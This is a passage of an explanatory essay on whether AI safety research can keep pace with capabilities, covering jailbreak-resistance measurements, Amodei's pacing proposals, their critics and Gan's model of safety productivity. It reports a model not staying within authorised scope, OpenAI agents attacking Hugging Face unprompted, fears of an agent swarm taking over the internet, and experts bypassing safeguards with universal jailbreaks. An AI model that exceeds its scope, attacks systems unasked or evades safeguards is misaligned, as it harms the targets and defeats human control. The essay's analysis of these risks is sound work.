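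Checking sometimes catches a fault before the public can use a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But OpenAI had still made a more capable model before it knew how to make that model stay within its instructions.

### How long safeguards last

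Safeguards against misuse are easier to measure. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is a way round these refusals, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that this time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a later test in which the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

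The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A 40-fold improvement in safeguards is more than five doublings, but it doesn't show that safeguards are improving faster than capabilities, because nobody knows how to convert hours of expert work into ability at a task. The six hours needed to find a universal jailbreak is also less than a day's work, and whoever finds one can use it until the company blocks it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the team he leads at the institute had bypassed the safeguards of every leading system it had tested.

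The protection varies widely between models. The research non-profit FAR.AI tried the same set of publicly known attacks on four leading models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two. Protection against these attacks therefore exists, but some companies have not adopted it, and a criminal blocked by one model can use another.

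More capable models are not automatically safer either. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. On many of the tests, including some meant to measure truthfulness, more capable models scored higher. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". On other tests, such as those for knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. Davies later found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed gains in resistance to companies' investment in engineering.

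### The case for slowing down

If capability research is pulling ahead, companies could slow it down until safety research catches up, an approach called pacing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the basic reason for pacing, which is that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe. Automated research shortens the time they need, but they may still not have enough.

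In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he wrote, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

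Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models far more informative, and believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on alignment, testing, more careful operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

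He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, but the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

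In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law to control the pace of AI development and described the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It had also begun waiting 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to develop future models. He asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

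Safety research is exempt from Anthropic's 14-day rule, so safety researchers can use a new model two weeks before capability researchers can. The exemption directly addresses the relative speed of the two kinds of research, and is a small example of differential technological development.

### Weeks of delay or years

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks these measures are useful but much too small. Using the group's model, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day rule, if kept up, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

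Anthropic's six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they show the effect's rough size.

Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replied that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

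Neither Amodei nor Lifland bases his estimate of the time needed on a measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out if he were wrong. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement, though accepting it requires less trust in research that nobody has done yet.

Other critics object to the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Evaluators based at the company could come to want jobs there, and bank supervisors have power only because governments impose them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that no outsider saw the original training date, so nobody can verify the delay. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products.

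Some people in the industry oppose any legal limit on the speed of AI development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argued that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who would control AI, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams protect those companies from competition. The article adds that Google had launched four new models since mid-October. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind rivals that keep releasing models at this pace.

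Slowing down also means, as Andreessen complained, that some people will die whom faster progress would have saved. Amodei does not deny this. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

### Slow adoption as extra time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the study of rejected papers, think society may already have the time it needs to make AI safe. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they argued that a technology changes the world only when people adopt it, which usually takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods. Hospitals and banks are slow to trust AI with decisions where mistakes could do serious harm. In the meantime people can discover and correct harms, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than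 restrict AI research.

This argument is strong for harms that spread as customers adopt a product, such as lost jobs or bad medical advice, but weaker for harms that need no customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test at OpenAI, so the attack did not depend on a hospital or bank adopting them first. AI companies also adopt their own products quickly. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker.

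Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the attack did little damage and that better security would have stopped it. Their case depends on future failures also staying small enough to learn from.

### How productive safety research has to be

Whether a year of delay is enough depends on safety productivity, or how much protection a given amount of safety research provides. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asked how high safety productivity must be for a regulator to meet two limits at once. The first is a ceiling on the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month. The second is a deadline, so that slowing down does not let a rival overtake.

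In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard from every later model, both from running it and from moving to a stronger one.

His numerical example covers the period from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, and a rival would need about 12 more to catch up, so the company has 30 months. The calculation then goes as follows:

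- Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month. At that rate, catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average.
- The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or a chance of about 5 per cent each month. Safety research must therefore divide the hazard by 57, which means halving it about 5.8 times.
- With the usual 5 per cent of computing power, a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of the remaining hazard. Using all the computing power makes progress only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
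- All the halvings together take 17.2 months.

Since 17.2 is 0.57 of 30, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. Dividing 17.2 months by lower values shows how quickly the time needed grows:

| Productivity relative to the assumed value | Least time needed to meet the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months |
| 0.69 | 25 months |
| 0.57 | 30 months |
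| 0.25 | almost 6 years |
| 0.1 | more than 14 years |

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but not enough, because a company that spends all its computing power on safety for 30 months never develops the final model. Gan found a workable policy in which the company first spends a year on safety research alone. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value.

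At that level, the policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers would get no service for the whole 30 months and would lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

Many people would not call 8 per cent safe. If the ceiling were a tenth as high, the same formula would give a minimum of 27 months, and productivity would have to be at least 0.9 times the assumed value.

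Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about this number. An extra year or two could make a great difference if productivity is near the top of the table, but only a slowdown of many years would be enough if it is near the bottom.

Gan stresses that nobody has measured safety productivity. He estimated it from the judgements of the AI Futures Project. In one example, the project put the risk at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent if companies had to show that their systems were safe. Gan treated that requirement as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk by that much. The figure of 0.57 is therefore a fraction of an estimate that rests on forecasters' opinions and a modelling assumption.

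Other forecasters put the risk much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These lower estimates do not change the 0.57, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. The result is more sensitive to whether lessons from today's models still apply to much stronger ones. If some do not, the company needs more research to get the same protection.

The available measurements cannot be converted into a hazard rate. Nobody claims that closing 85 per cent of the gap on deception tests removes 85 per cent of the hazard. If it did, Anthropic's agents would have achieved 2.7 of the 5.8 halvings within two days. Jailbreak times cannot be converted either, because they concern misuse by people, whereas Gan's catastrophe is a loss of control over the AI itself.

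Better evidence would be valuable even if it only confirmed the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan calculates that the cheapest policy of this kind would then start with seven and a half months of safety research, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five years' value instead of 13 per cent. Without such evidence, a regulator has to choose who bears the uncertainty. A strict ceiling on risk could delay AI by years if safety research turns out to be unproductive. Fixing the shares of computing power that go to safety and capability research would keep development on a known schedule but leave the public with an unknown risk.
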